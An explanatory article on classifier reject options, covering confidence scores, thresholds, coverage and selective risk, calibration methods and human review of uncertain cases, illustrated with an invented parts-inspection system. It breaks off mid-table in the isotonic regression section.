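# Rejecting Uncertain Classifier Decisions: Confidence Scores, Thresholds and Human Review

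## How a reject option works

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a handwritten digit as one of the ten numerals, or a photographed machine part as "sound" or "cracked". By default, it gives an answer every time, even when that answer is little better than a guess. A reject option is a rule that lets the classifier withhold a decision and pass the case to a person. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, define the rule by a confidence score, which measures certainty, and a threshold that the score must reach before the classifier's answer counts. Other writers mostly mean the same thing by deferring, abstaining, escalating or selective classification.

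Operators, deployers and certifiers want different things from the confidence score. The operator decides the cases the system hands over, and wants the score to pick out cases that need human review. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system into service and is responsible for the threshold, wants to know in advance how many errors will go uncaught and how many operators to employ. The certifier, an authority or assessor who judges whether the system may go into service, wants evidence about the error rate that an outsider can check.

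### From photograph to decision

Take an invented inspection system: a camera photographs metal parts on a production line, and a classifier sorts them into sound, scratched and cracked. For each photograph the classifier, typically a neural network, computes one raw number per class. These numbers have no fixed scale, so a function known as softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

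pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw number for class k, pₖ is that class's share, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a part gets raw numbers of 5 for sound, 2 for scratched and 1 for cracked. The shares are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The class with the largest share is the proposed answer, and that share is the confidence score. If the threshold is 0.9, this part's score is above it, so the part continues down the line without human inspection.

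The next part gets scores of 3, 2.5 and 0.5, which give shares of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. "Sound" still has the largest share, but 0.59 is below the threshold, so the photograph goes to the operator, who decides. The formula guarantees only that the shares are positive and add up to 1, even though they look like probabilities.

In a factory, "reject" normally means scrapping a part, but a reject option rejects the classifier's decision, and the part itself may be good. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) use "false reject" in the factory sense. A false reject wastes a good product, while a false accept may let a defect move further down the line. Their classifier sends ambiguous units to people to avoid both mistakes.

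### Coverage and selective risk

Before switching the system on, the deployer tests it on 1,000 photographs that experts have already labelled. The classifier gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. With the threshold at 0.9, the photographs divide as follows.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Rejected | 234 | 66 | 300 |
| All | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

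Coverage is the share of all cases that the machine decides alone, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted cases, here 14 out of 700, or 2%. These are the standard measures. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which set them out for modern neural networks, describes the whole system as a classifier paired with a function that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

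The drawback is that the operator also reviews 234 photographs that the classifier had right. Still, the rejected pile contains a much higher share of errors than a random 300 photographs would. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines rejection quality as the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected cases, divided by the same ratio over all cases. For the inspection system, that is 66/234 divided by 80/920, or about 3.2. Rejecting at random would give about 1.

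Raising the threshold shrinks the accepted pile and, if the score is any good, makes it cleaner. Lowering it does the reverse.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors sent to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 14 | 70% | 2% | 66 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 4 | 50% | 0.8% | 76 |

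The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. An uninformative score would produce a roughly flat line at 8%, because the accepted cases would have about the same error rate as the full set. With a useful score, the curve starts near zero and rises steeply towards the right, where the doubtful cases are accepted. The curve has no point at zero coverage. A system that rejects everything makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined because there are no accepted cases to divide by.

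Real curves have this shape too. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images, of which it got 708 wrong. With the top softmax share as the score, rejecting the 1,000 least trusted images removed 425 of those errors. Rejecting the next 1,000 removed another 185, and the next 1,000 only 55. At 50% coverage, 8 errors remained among the 5,000 accepted images. Human reviewers would therefore find many more errors among the first images rejected than among the last. This result comes from one network on an easy, clean set of pictures, so it doesn't show how steep the curve will be elsewhere.

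A threshold of 0.9 also does not carry over from one system to another. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of surface-defect inspection, used a threshold of 0.90 on a classifier that got 268 of 270 test images right. Yet 237 of the images (88%) scored below the threshold and went to human review, leaving a coverage of 12%. Review caught both errors, but the other 235 answers sent there were correct, a far higher share than their scores suggested. A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are correct. The scores in this study were not calibrated, and the developers had not searched systematically for a better threshold.

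Coverage and selective risk also don't distinguish between types of error. If only 50 of 1,000 parts have defects, a classifier that calls every part sound is 95% accurate but finds no defects. Fischer and Wollstadt found a milder version of this problem in data from 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours. At high thresholds, accuracy among the accepted cases rose, but recall, the share of one chosen class that the classifier finds, fell. Hasler and Fischer (2024), in *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, add that the usual curves are hard for non-experts to read and don't show which cases are rejected. In a medical system, it matters whether those are mostly ill or mostly healthy people. Hasler and Fischer suggest plotting counts for each combination of true and predicted class. For the inspection system, such a plot would show whether the 14 accepted errors are cracked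 parts that the classifier called sound or scratched parts that it called cracked.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case lies between known classes, as when a faint dark line on a part could be a scratch or a crack. A novel case resembles nothing in the training data, for example a new type of part or an ordinary part photographed by a broken camera.

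More training photographs often do not resolve ambiguity. If scratches and cracks of a certain size look identical from above, photographs taken from that angle lack the information needed to tell them apart, however many are collected. Ambiguity also arises when a model is too simple for the true boundary between the classes, and extra data does not fix that mismatch either. New data can help with novelty, which comes from a lack of relevant examples, but no training set covers every situation. Hendrickx and colleagues also list failing sensors, gradual change in the incoming cases, and inputs deliberately built to mislead the classifier.

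The top softmax share detects ambiguity fairly well, because when two classes have similar scores they split the total and the top share drops. It is less suited to detecting novelty, because the shares must add up to 1 over the known classes, with none reserved for anything else. A glove left on the conveyor could therefore be classified as "cracked" with a score of 0.95. Designers can instead place a separate filter in front of the classifier to compare each new case with the training data and reject unusual ones. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, such filters are typically used only for novelty, because they can't see the classifier's output and so miss many of its ordinary mistakes.

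Gogulapati's results partly fit that division. At 50% coverage, a score that measured how far an image lay from the typical member of its predicted class left 48 errors among the accepted images, compared with 8 for the top softmax share. But the test contained only ordinary images from the ten familiar classes, so it doesn't show how well either score would work on very unusual images.

The distinction also matters to the operator. If a photograph is ambiguous, the operator may not be able to classify the part from it either, and may have to walk over and pick the part up. In a novel case, the operator can often see at once what has happened.

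### Outside thresholds and trained abstention

In the approach described so far, the model learns to tell sound parts from defective ones, and somebody sets the threshold afterwards. Developers can also train a model to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (2019) is a neural network that learns to classify and to reject together. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that answers YES, NO or TBD. TBD means insufficient evidence, and the training data include examples labelled TBD.

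A yes-or-no classifier that gives 0.5 to each answer favors neither, and a threshold turns this into a rejection. A model with a TBD answer can instead put 0.9 on TBD, which amounts to a confident finding that the evidence does not settle the question. A deployer can combine the two designs, and the TBD model allows this by also outputting TBD when no answer reaches its threshold.

Training the two functions together can give better results, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, because each adapts to the other. It also requires more knowledge of the model and sometimes a new learning algorithm, and it makes the effects of classifying and rejecting impossible to separate inside the model. Condessa and colleagues note that changing the share of rejected cases may mean retraining a model with a built-in reject option. A threshold outside the model is a single number that the deployer can change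 in a minute and a certifier can read. That seems a considerable advantage wherever someone is accountable for the setting.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, distinguishes abstention as a valid result of the task from the decision to send a finished result to human review. If the file the model is given does not support a verdict, "indeterminate" is the correct answer, and a system can be confident in it and close the case without human review.

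### Origins in character reading

The reject option comes from machines that read print. The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey, *Automatic Character Recognition*, credits the Farrington company with pioneering the use of an optical reader in production, at Reader's Digest in 1955. Banks preferred digits in magnetic ink. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) describes an early magnetic-ink reader, ERMA, which compared the signal from each character with 14 stored patterns: ten digits and four special symbols. ERMA accepted the best match only if every other pattern's match fell below a set fraction of the best one. Otherwise, it reported that it could not identify the character. Lowering the fraction reduced misreadings but increased rejects.

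In 1957 C. K. Chow treated identifying signals as a problem in statistical decision theory. As Griffin and colleagues summarize it, his rule assigns each possible signal either a class or the statement "no identification is possible", whichever has the lowest expected loss.

People keyed in what the reading machines could not read. Rabinow's 1960 patent application, *Reading machine output controller responsive to reject signals*, describes the process. A reject signal stops the paper feed, a display shows the operator the gap and the characters around it, and a typewriter switches on. The operator types the missing character, which takes its place in the output, and restarts the machine. One operator could look after several machines. The National Bureau of Standards survey estimated that a $300,000 reader that rejected 35% of documents could still pay for itself where the workload would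 otherwise need 50 or more keypunch operators.

By the 1990s, OCR systems gave a confidence value between 0 and 1 with their output. In *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) describe having people key in the fields that fall below a confidence threshold, much as one would today. They already ask that the confidence value track the probability of a correct reading. In one test on forms from the 1990 US census, the competing systems misread between 40% and 80% of the answer fields, but when the best system rejected half of the fields, its error rate on the rest fell to 6.3%.

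## What a confidence score must tell its reader

Suppose an engineer squares every confidence score in the inspection system, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.59 becomes 0.35. If the deployer also moves the threshold from 0.9 to 0.81, the same 700 photographs pass, including the same 14 errors, and the same 300 go to the operator. The outcome is the same because squaring keeps the scores in the same order. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) state the general rule that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the accepted cases at a given coverage, and therefore the selective risk, unchanged.

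A confidence score needs a stated meaning if a person will read it on its own, work out a threshold from costs or use it to compare two versions of a model. If the score is used only with a threshold tuned on labelled cases, it just has to rank cases well.

### Ranking and meaning

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for rejection. If each of the 1,000 test photographs gets a score of 0.92, the system's overall accuracy, the scores are perfectly calibrated because 92% of the answers are correct. But no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because they all have the same score. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, warn of a more realistic version of this problem, in which a calibrated score still ranks individual cases unreliably.

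Rabanser and Papernot compare real scores with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With 920 right answers in 1,000, the ideal score would keep selective risk at zero up to 92% coverage. The inspection system's selective risk is 2% at 70% coverage and 5% at 90%, both above the ideal of zero. Rabanser and Papernot tried to close such gaps in three networks using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides the raw numbers by a constant before the softmax step, made the stated probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes the order of the cases.

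Temperature scaling keeps the classes in order within one photograph, but it can change how photographs rank by confidence. Suppose one photograph has raw scores of 2, 0 and −10 and another has 2.8, 0 and 0. Their top softmax shares are 0.88 and 0.89. Dividing all the raw scores by 2 changes the shares to 0.73 and 0.67, which reverses their order. Other calibration methods sort scores into a few bins and give every case in a bin the same value. A threshold cannot separate tied cases, so the useful order within each bin is lost.

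Calibrated scores make a threshold easier to maintain. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, accept that rejection does not strictly require calibration. Without it, however, the deployer has to find a new threshold after every retraining and every significant shift in the incoming data. If version 2 of the inspection model output the squares of the old scores, it would rank the parts exactly as well as before. But if nobody moved the threshold from 0.9, only parts that used to score about 0.95 or more would pass, and coverage would fall from 70% to somewhere between 50% and 70%.

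Calculating a threshold directly from costs also requires the score to be the probability that the decision is correct. Suppose a review costs €1, an accepted error costs €20 and the operator is always right. Review is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, so decisions with scores below 0.95 should go to review.

A stated meaning lets people who took no part in the test use its result, though someone still has to check those probabilities against labelled cases. Kivimäki and colleagues also expect calibrated scores to make monitoring easier. While calibration holds, the average score of a day's accepted parts estimates the classifier's accuracy on them before anyone has inspected them.

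### Six demands on a score

A confidence score expresses confidence that something is true, so the deployer has to specify what that is. Basware, the Finnish software company in Kivimäki and colleagues' study, extracts information from PDF invoices. It processes an invoice automatically only if its system is confident enough about five fields: invoice number, issue date, subtotal, tax and total. The deployer needs to know how likely it is that all five are right, and separate scores for the fields are not enough to work this out. If each field is right on 95% of invoices, all five could be right on anywhere from 75% to 95% of them, depending on how often the errors fall on the same invoices. If the errors are independent, the figure is 77%.

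Kivimäki and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict whether all five fields are correct, which is what the company acts on, and calibrated its output. At the precision Basware already required, the share of invoices it could process automatically rose from 65.6% to 73.2%. Better ranking probably explains this gain, since calibration mainly rescaled the scores. The chance that a randomly chosen correct invoice scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one rose from 0.795 to 0.911.

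The thesis *Determine and explain confidence in predicting violations on inland ships* distinguishes the chance that a ship is in violation from the chance that the prediction about it is right. If a ship has a 5% chance of a violation, a prediction of "no violation" may be very reliable, but an inspector who sees only "0.05" could think the model is unsure.

A confidence score also needs a scale, and the most useful scale is probability. Nobody can derive an error rate from a bare "uncertainty of 1.2" without further testing. *Certainty Groups*, a paper on neural networks in industry, likewise criticizes many established uncertainty scores as hard to act on.

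A probability holds for a particular population of cases, and the deployer should name that population. Kivimäki and colleagues calibrated their score on single-page invoices whose layout matched a known template, so the calibration isn't guaranteed to hold for a three-page invoice from a new supplier. A score can also be right on average for a population but wrong for groups within it. Suppose a classifier gives 200 parts a score of 0.9 and gets 180 of them right, which matches the score. If 150 of the parts are matte and 50 are glossy, it might be right on 144 of the matte parts (96%) and only 36 of the glossy ones (72%). The score is calibrated for the mixture but too high for a batch of glossy parts.

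Small changes in a case should not cause surprising jumps in its score. If an operator photographs the same part twice and gets scores of 0.93 and 0.71, a threshold between them passes the part once and fails it once for no visible reason. Basware's older system relied mainly on how many of its six models agreed. That count can take only six values, so the score drops a whole step when one model's answer changes.

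A reader should also be able to find out how much data a score is based on, because 0.9 looks the same whether it comes from 10 past answers or 1,000. If 9 of 10 comparable past answers were right, the observed rate is 90%, but a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If 900 of 1,000 were right, the interval runs from 88% to 92%.

Finally, a confidence score must come with a reason for the uncertainty. An operator who receives a photograph marked only "0.59" still has to work out what that reason is. A note such as "Scratched or cracked: dark line near the left edge" shows them where to look.

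Operators probably depend most on the named event, steady behavior and the reason, because they see one case at a time and cannot check a long-run frequency during a shift. A certifier judges thousands of cases together and needs the event, the probability scale, the population and the amount of data, since an error rate means little without them. DNV (2018), a company that assesses and certifies industrial systems, asked in a position paper for rigorous treatment of uncertainty and for penalties on wrong predictions with serious consequences. An occasional odd jump in the score matters less to a certifier if the error rate holds, but operators may well lose trust in the system.

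### What common scores mean

Several scores start from the same softmax shares. For the doubtful part with shares of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, the top share is 0.59. The margin is the gap between the two leading classes, here 0.23. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For this part, the entropy H is about 1.2 bits, compared with about 0.4 bits for the clear part with a top share of 0.94. Entropy is zero when one class has the entire share and highest when all classes have equal shares, which is about 1.6 bits for three classes. Unlike a confidence score, entropy rises as the classifier becomes less certain, so the system has to reject high values instead of low ones.

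With two classes, top share, margin and entropy all rank cases in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one is used if the threshold is tuned. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, suppose one case has shares of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another has shares of 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The first case is safer by top share and entropy but much riskier by margin, because its two leading classes are almost level.

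An ensemble vote counts how many of several models give the same answer. Five votes out of six is easy to understand, but it measures only agreement. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so 5/6 does not mean an 83% chance of being right.

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues is based on distance. Their method discards untypical training examples from each class, then measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of each class. The score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. If a classifier labels a part "sound", but the part lies 4 units from the nearest typical sound part and 2 from the nearest scratched one, its trust score is 0.5, a sign that the label may be wrong.

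On five small data sets with relatively few features, the trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the models' own scores did. It gave little or no improvement on pictures of digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. Under the assumptions of the accompanying theorem, a high trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which may itself be wrong on ambiguous cases.

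The trust score is a ratio, so it also loses the absolute distance. A part 2 units from its predicted class and 3 units from the nearest other class scores 1.5, and so does a glove on the conveyor that is 100 units from "cracked" and 150 units from "scratched".

| Score | What an example value means | Demands it meets | Demands it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax share, 0.59 | The proposed class has 59% of a total divided among the known classes | Refers to one label; runs from 0 to 1 | Not a tested probability until someone calibrates it; gives no reason; can jump |
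| Margin, 0.23 | The proposed class leads the runner-up by 0.23 | Points to the rival class, which is part of a reason | Not a probability of being correct |
| Entropy, 1.2 bits | The shares are spread fairly evenly over three classes | Takes every class into account | Names no event; not a probability; runs in the opposite direction |
| Ensemble vote, 5 of 6 | Five of six models gave this answer | Easy to state; states the number of voters | Agreement is not correctness; moves in steps |
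| Trust score, 2 | The case is twice as far from the nearest other class as from the proposed one | The nearest examples can serve as a reason | Not a probability; has no fixed upper limit; hides cases far from everything |

None of these numbers comes with a named population or a test size, so the deployer has to supply both in writing.

### A score made from similar past cases

In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (2020), a Dutch group, van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, set out to design a score for the person reading it. They require the measure to be accurate, predictable, transparent and explainable. An accurate measure gives high confidence that advice is right when it is right, and high confidence that it is wrong when it is wrong. A predictable measure rises or falls steadily as evidence accumulates for or against the advice. A measure is transparent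 if users can understand the calculation fairly easily, and explainable if the system can give reasons for a single value. Drawing on the literature, they rated the existing kinds of measure as follows.

| Kind of measure | Accurate | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for a whole test set, such as overall accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model's own scores, such as softmax | Yes | No | No | No |
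| Rescaled scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outputs of models that are probabilistic by design | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Votes, as in an ensemble of decision trees | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No kind of confidence score has all four properties. The "yes" for the accuracy of a model's own scores seems generous given *RobustDefect-LLM*, the surface-defect study in which 235 of the classifier's 268 correct answers scored below 0.90. The rating is easier to understand given the group's own test of accuracy, which checks only whether a measure points in the right direction. The test treats a score of 0.02 on a correct answer the same as a score of 0.98, so it does not show whether the stated values match observed frequencies.

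Their alternative works from stored cases. The system keeps a memory of fixed size that holds past cases with their true labels, and it drops the oldest when a new one arrives. For each new piece of advice it selects the k most similar past cases. It separates those whose true label matches the advice from those with a different label, and then computes

C = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

W₊ is the total weight of the matching cases and W₋ is the total weight of the others. The result ranges from −1, when every similar case contradicts the advice, to +1, when every one supports it.

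In the simplest version, every case has a weight of 1. If the classifier calls a part sound and the memory yields 20 similar parts, 17 sound and 3 not, the score is (17 − 3)/20 = 0.70. This is the surplus of supporting over opposing cases, divided by the total. The same evidence can also be expressed as the share of cases that support the advice, which is 17/20 = 0.85, or 85%. An earlier version of the measure, in *ICM* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), ran from 0 to 1 and would have given 0.85.

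Someone who mistakes the surplus for a probability will set the wrong threshold. A deployer who wants at least 80% support and enters 0.80 will send this part to review, even though it has 85% support. Adding 1 to the surplus and dividing by 2 gives the share of supporting cases, so a threshold of 0.80 requires 18 of the 20 cases, or 90%. The group's proposed standard explanation for users makes this confusion more likely because it includes the score. For this part, users would read that the confidence is 0.70 and that the advice was correct in 17 of 20 similar cases.

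The 85% is the share among only 20 neighbours. If they are treated as a random sample, they are consistent with a true rate between about 64% and 95%. The formula also counts the true labels of the past cases, not whether the classifier got them right, so the score does not directly show that the classifier often gets a certain type of part wrong.

With k = 2 and equal weights, the score can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it changes abruptly when one neighbour replaces another. The more elaborate versions smooth these changes by giving closer cases more weight. But all versions divide by the total weight, so a strange case can still score +1 if its distant neighbours agree. An operator would have to look at the neighbours to notice this problem with the glove on the conveyor.

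van der Waa and colleagues tested the most elaborate version on handwritten digits and on heart disease diagnoses, with three types of classifier for each. By their measure of accuracy, it did about as well as the classifiers' own scores. In a separate ship-positioning study, it was 87% accurate at judging a neural network's predictions. It also adapted to an artificial shift in the data almost as well as a model that the researchers retrained after every case, though it needs the true labels of the new cases to do that.

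#### What users made of it

The first user experiment involved professionals who use an autopilot to keep ships in position. A support system warns them when the ship is likely to drift. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, interviewed five of these experts about the case-based score, a softmax score and a score from a second model trained to predict when the first is right. The experts rated how well they understood each score, then explained it in their own words, and the researchers judged their understanding from the explanations.

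The five experts understood the case-based score best, but according to the 2020 account they at first preferred the softmax score, because they thought estimating confidence was difficult and expected a good measure to be complex. The 2018 report adds that three of the five leaned towards the second-model score by the end, although their own explanations of a confidence value resembled the case-based method. All five overestimated their understanding of the complex methods. Two saw no use for a confidence score because they thought a system should give correct predictions or none. When the interviewers presented realistic situations, the experts on average preferred the case-based explanations. Five interviews are enough to show that people may prefer a score they understand less well, but too few to show how common this is.

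The second experiment was an online survey of 40 people. They imagined a familiar self-driving car that advises them to switch on its automatic mode and states its confidence. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much three kinds of information would matter to their decision: past experience with the car's advice, predictions about future conditions such as weather, and an understanding of the algorithm. The ratings differed (χ²(2) = 16.77, p < 0.001). Past experience (p < 0.001) and future conditions (p = 0.004) both mattered more than understanding the algorithm, but did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.115).

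The participants also ranked five ways of presenting the car's advice, again with clear differences (χ²(4) = 39.38, p < 0.001). A general summary of past experience ranked above the same summary with a specific example of the advice turning out to be wrong (p = 0.001), above information about future conditions (p = 0.019) and above no explanation (p < 0.001). It did not rank significantly above a description of the present situation.

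The paper's results show the opposite of its conclusion, which states that participants especially liked explanations that highlighted specific experiences. The paper treats the finding better in its discussion section, where it suggests that people may prefer information that confirms what they already believe and argues that a system should show contrary cases anyway. For the part with 17 supporting cases and 3 against, that means showing the 3 as well.

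Neither experiment measured whether people made better decisions with the score. The experts gave opinions in interviews and the survey participants imagined a car, so the results concern understanding and preference. The survey supports putting a track record before an explanation of the algorithm. It supports the case-based formula less directly, because a deployer could show a similar track record beside a calibrated softmax score.

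### Reasons for a rejection

An operator with a rejected case needs to know why the system did not decide, but most explanation methods address why a model chose a class. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a method that works with any classifier and any reject option. It creates many slightly altered copies of the rejected case, records which ones the system rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. A person can read the tree, but it imitates the reject rule only for cases close to this one.

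The tree yields two kinds of explanation. One lists the features that most influence rejection in similar cases. The other is a counterfactual, a small change that would have led the system to accept the case, such as "if the dark line were 0.2 mm shorter". The counterfactuals usually involved about one feature, so they were easy to understand.

Artelt and colleagues tested whether the explanations were true by creating rejections with a known cause. They added random noise to 30% of the features in four data sets, three medical and one on wine, and kept the cases that the system rejected because of the noise. A complete explanation would include every noisy feature. Across the data sets and three types of classifier, the feature lists included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features on average, and the counterfactuals between 4% and 50%. These shares are low partly because some explanations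 are short, and an explanation with one feature cannot cover several causes. An operator should start with the features in the explanation but also check the rest of the case, which may contain other problems.

Exact explanations are possible for some simple models. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) deals with linear models, which add up weighted features and reject a case when the total falls between two thresholds. Its method searches for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the rejection, whatever the other features are. A certifier can check that guarantee, which a locally fitted tree does not offer. However, the method applies only to a simple class of models, which excludes the inspection system's neural network.

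Explanations can also cover a whole group of rejections. In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) used Tsetlin machines, models built from short logical rules, to predict bankruptcy among 250 companies. A probabilistic version classified each company 100 times, with random variation between runs. A prediction counted as uncertain if between 20% and 80% of the runs gave "bankrupt". The researchers then trained another machine to tell uncertain predictions from certain ones, and its rules reduced to the statement that a prediction is uncertain when the company's competitiveness is average.

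That rule makes sense given the data, in which every company with negative competitiveness went bankrupt and none with positive competitiveness did. Of the 56 companies in between, 52 survived and 4 failed. The proposed system would send 52 companies, 20.8% of the total, to a person, along with the rule.

All 52 were survivors, however. The probabilistic machine gave the wrong answer the higher probability for each of them, while an ordinary Tsetlin machine trained alongside it classified companies with average competitiveness as survivors and was right 98.4% of the time overall. Most of this review work therefore came from the choice of model, not from companies that were hard to classify. The explanation is useful because it reveals this and shows that the 52 cases belong to a single group, which an expert might settle with one decision.

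Abeyrathna and Hafver simulated an expert who would call every company with average competitiveness a survivor. They added 500 training cases in which any "bankrupt" companies in that group were relabelled as survivors. Accuracy rose to nearly 99.5%, but no real expert took part, and changing the labels removed the exceptions that made the group uncertain. The experiment shows how feedback could enter the model, but gives little evidence that people decide better when they see the reason for a rejection.

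*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that explains a model's uncertainty through learned concepts, which are recurring patterns in the data, and uses those concepts to choose which cases to reject. The concepts detected unfamiliar data, and using them to reject cases worked better than using uncertainty alone. Deployers therefore have a reason to collect the explanations of rejected cases as well as show them to operators. If many rejected photographs share a pattern such as glare, cleaning a lamp may help more than changing the threshold.

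## Calibrating a classifier's score and checking it

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s from 0 to 1

A score is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers that get a score of s, a fraction s is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and note that no real system meets it exactly. Nobody could confirm that a system met it, either, because that would take an unlimited number of cases at every score. In practice, calibrating a score means bringing it close to this definition and estimating the remaining gap.

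The condition concerns only the proposed class. Suppose the inspection classifier gives 100 parts the same shares: 0.90 for sound, 0.08 for scratched and 0.02 for cracked. If 90 turn out to be sound, 2 scratched and 8 cracked, the top score is perfectly calibrated, yet cracks are four times as common as stated. A deployer who worries mainly about missed cracks needs class-wise calibration:

P(true class is k | pₖ = p) = p, for every class k and every p

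Of the parts with a share of 0.02 for "cracked", 2% must be cracked, and the same must hold for every other class and value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also describes full multiclass calibration, which requires the whole list of shares to be right at once. Lane thinks this could matter in safety-critical systems, where an unlikely class may have the worst consequences.

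A deployer can also require calibration within each group of cases:

P(correct | score = s, group = g) = s, for every s and every group g

Among the parts that scored 0.9, the classifier got 96% of the matte ones right but only 72% of the glossy ones, so its scores are not calibrated within each group. The requirement gets stricter as the groups get smaller. When each group holds a single case, calibration can't be checked directly, because a frequency can't be measured from one outcome.

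In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the expected loss for each individual input. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they estimated a weak network's losses with an average error of 0.28 when they used a strong network's probabilities and 0.96 when they used a weak network's. Applying a standard calibration method to the strong network's probabilities raised the error to 1.71, so correcting a score on average evidently does not always improve it for individual inputs.

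### Fitting a correction

Developers usually calibrate a classifier after training, by fitting a small correction to its output and leaving the classifier itself unchanged. Before training, they set aside two batches of labelled cases. They train the classifier on the rest, run it on the first batch, and fit the correction to the resulting scores and outcomes. Then they freeze the correction and measure how well calibrated the corrected scores are on the unused second batch.

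The correction cannot be fitted on the training cases. As Guo and colleagues explain, once a large network classifies nearly all of its training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. High confidence therefore looks justified on those cases. The second batch is also necessary, because a correction looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones.

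*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to microscope images of diatoms, single-celled algae that indicate water quality. The study used 25,522 images for training, 2,835 for calibration and 7,090 for testing. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.117 to 0.055. With a threshold of 0.934, the system then accepted 66.2% of the images.

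The calibration images were used to choose which saved version of the network to keep, to fit the correction and to set the threshold. Results on those images would therefore look too good, so the separate test images are important. The images cover 759 species, with fewer than four calibration images per species on average, which is far too few to check calibration for each one.

#### Temperature scaling

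Temperature scaling divides every raw output by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If a two-class classifier has raw outputs of 3 and 1, its top score without a correction is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the outputs become 1.5 and 0.5, and the top score falls to about 0.73. The chosen class stays the same, because dividing both numbers by 2 leaves the larger one larger. Temperatures above 1 lower the top score, and temperatures below 1 raise it.

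A computer finds T by minimizing the log loss on the calibration cases. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose there are 100 calibration cases, each with outputs of 3 and 1, and the classifier gets 73 of them right. The average log loss is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.58 at T = 2 and 0.61 at T = 4. It is lowest very close to T = 2, where the classifier's confidence of 0.73 matches its accuracy of 73%. Real cases have many different outputs, so T is a compromise among them.

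#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, works on two-class problems and fits two numbers, a and b:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here z is the classifier's raw output for one class, and q is the corrected probability of that class. The number a stretches or shrinks the outputs, much as a temperature does. The number b shifts them all by the same amount, which helps if the classifier is biased towards one class. The shift can also change the predicted class in close cases. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, an output of 0.5 has an original probability of 0.62 and a corrected one of 0.46, so the other class becomes more likely.

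According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Platt scaling works particularly well for support vector machines and boosted trees, whose probabilities tend to have an S-shaped distortion.

#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. It fits a staircase that never descends. Suppose the calibration cases look like this:

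| Original score | Cases | Correct | Observed share | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.50 |
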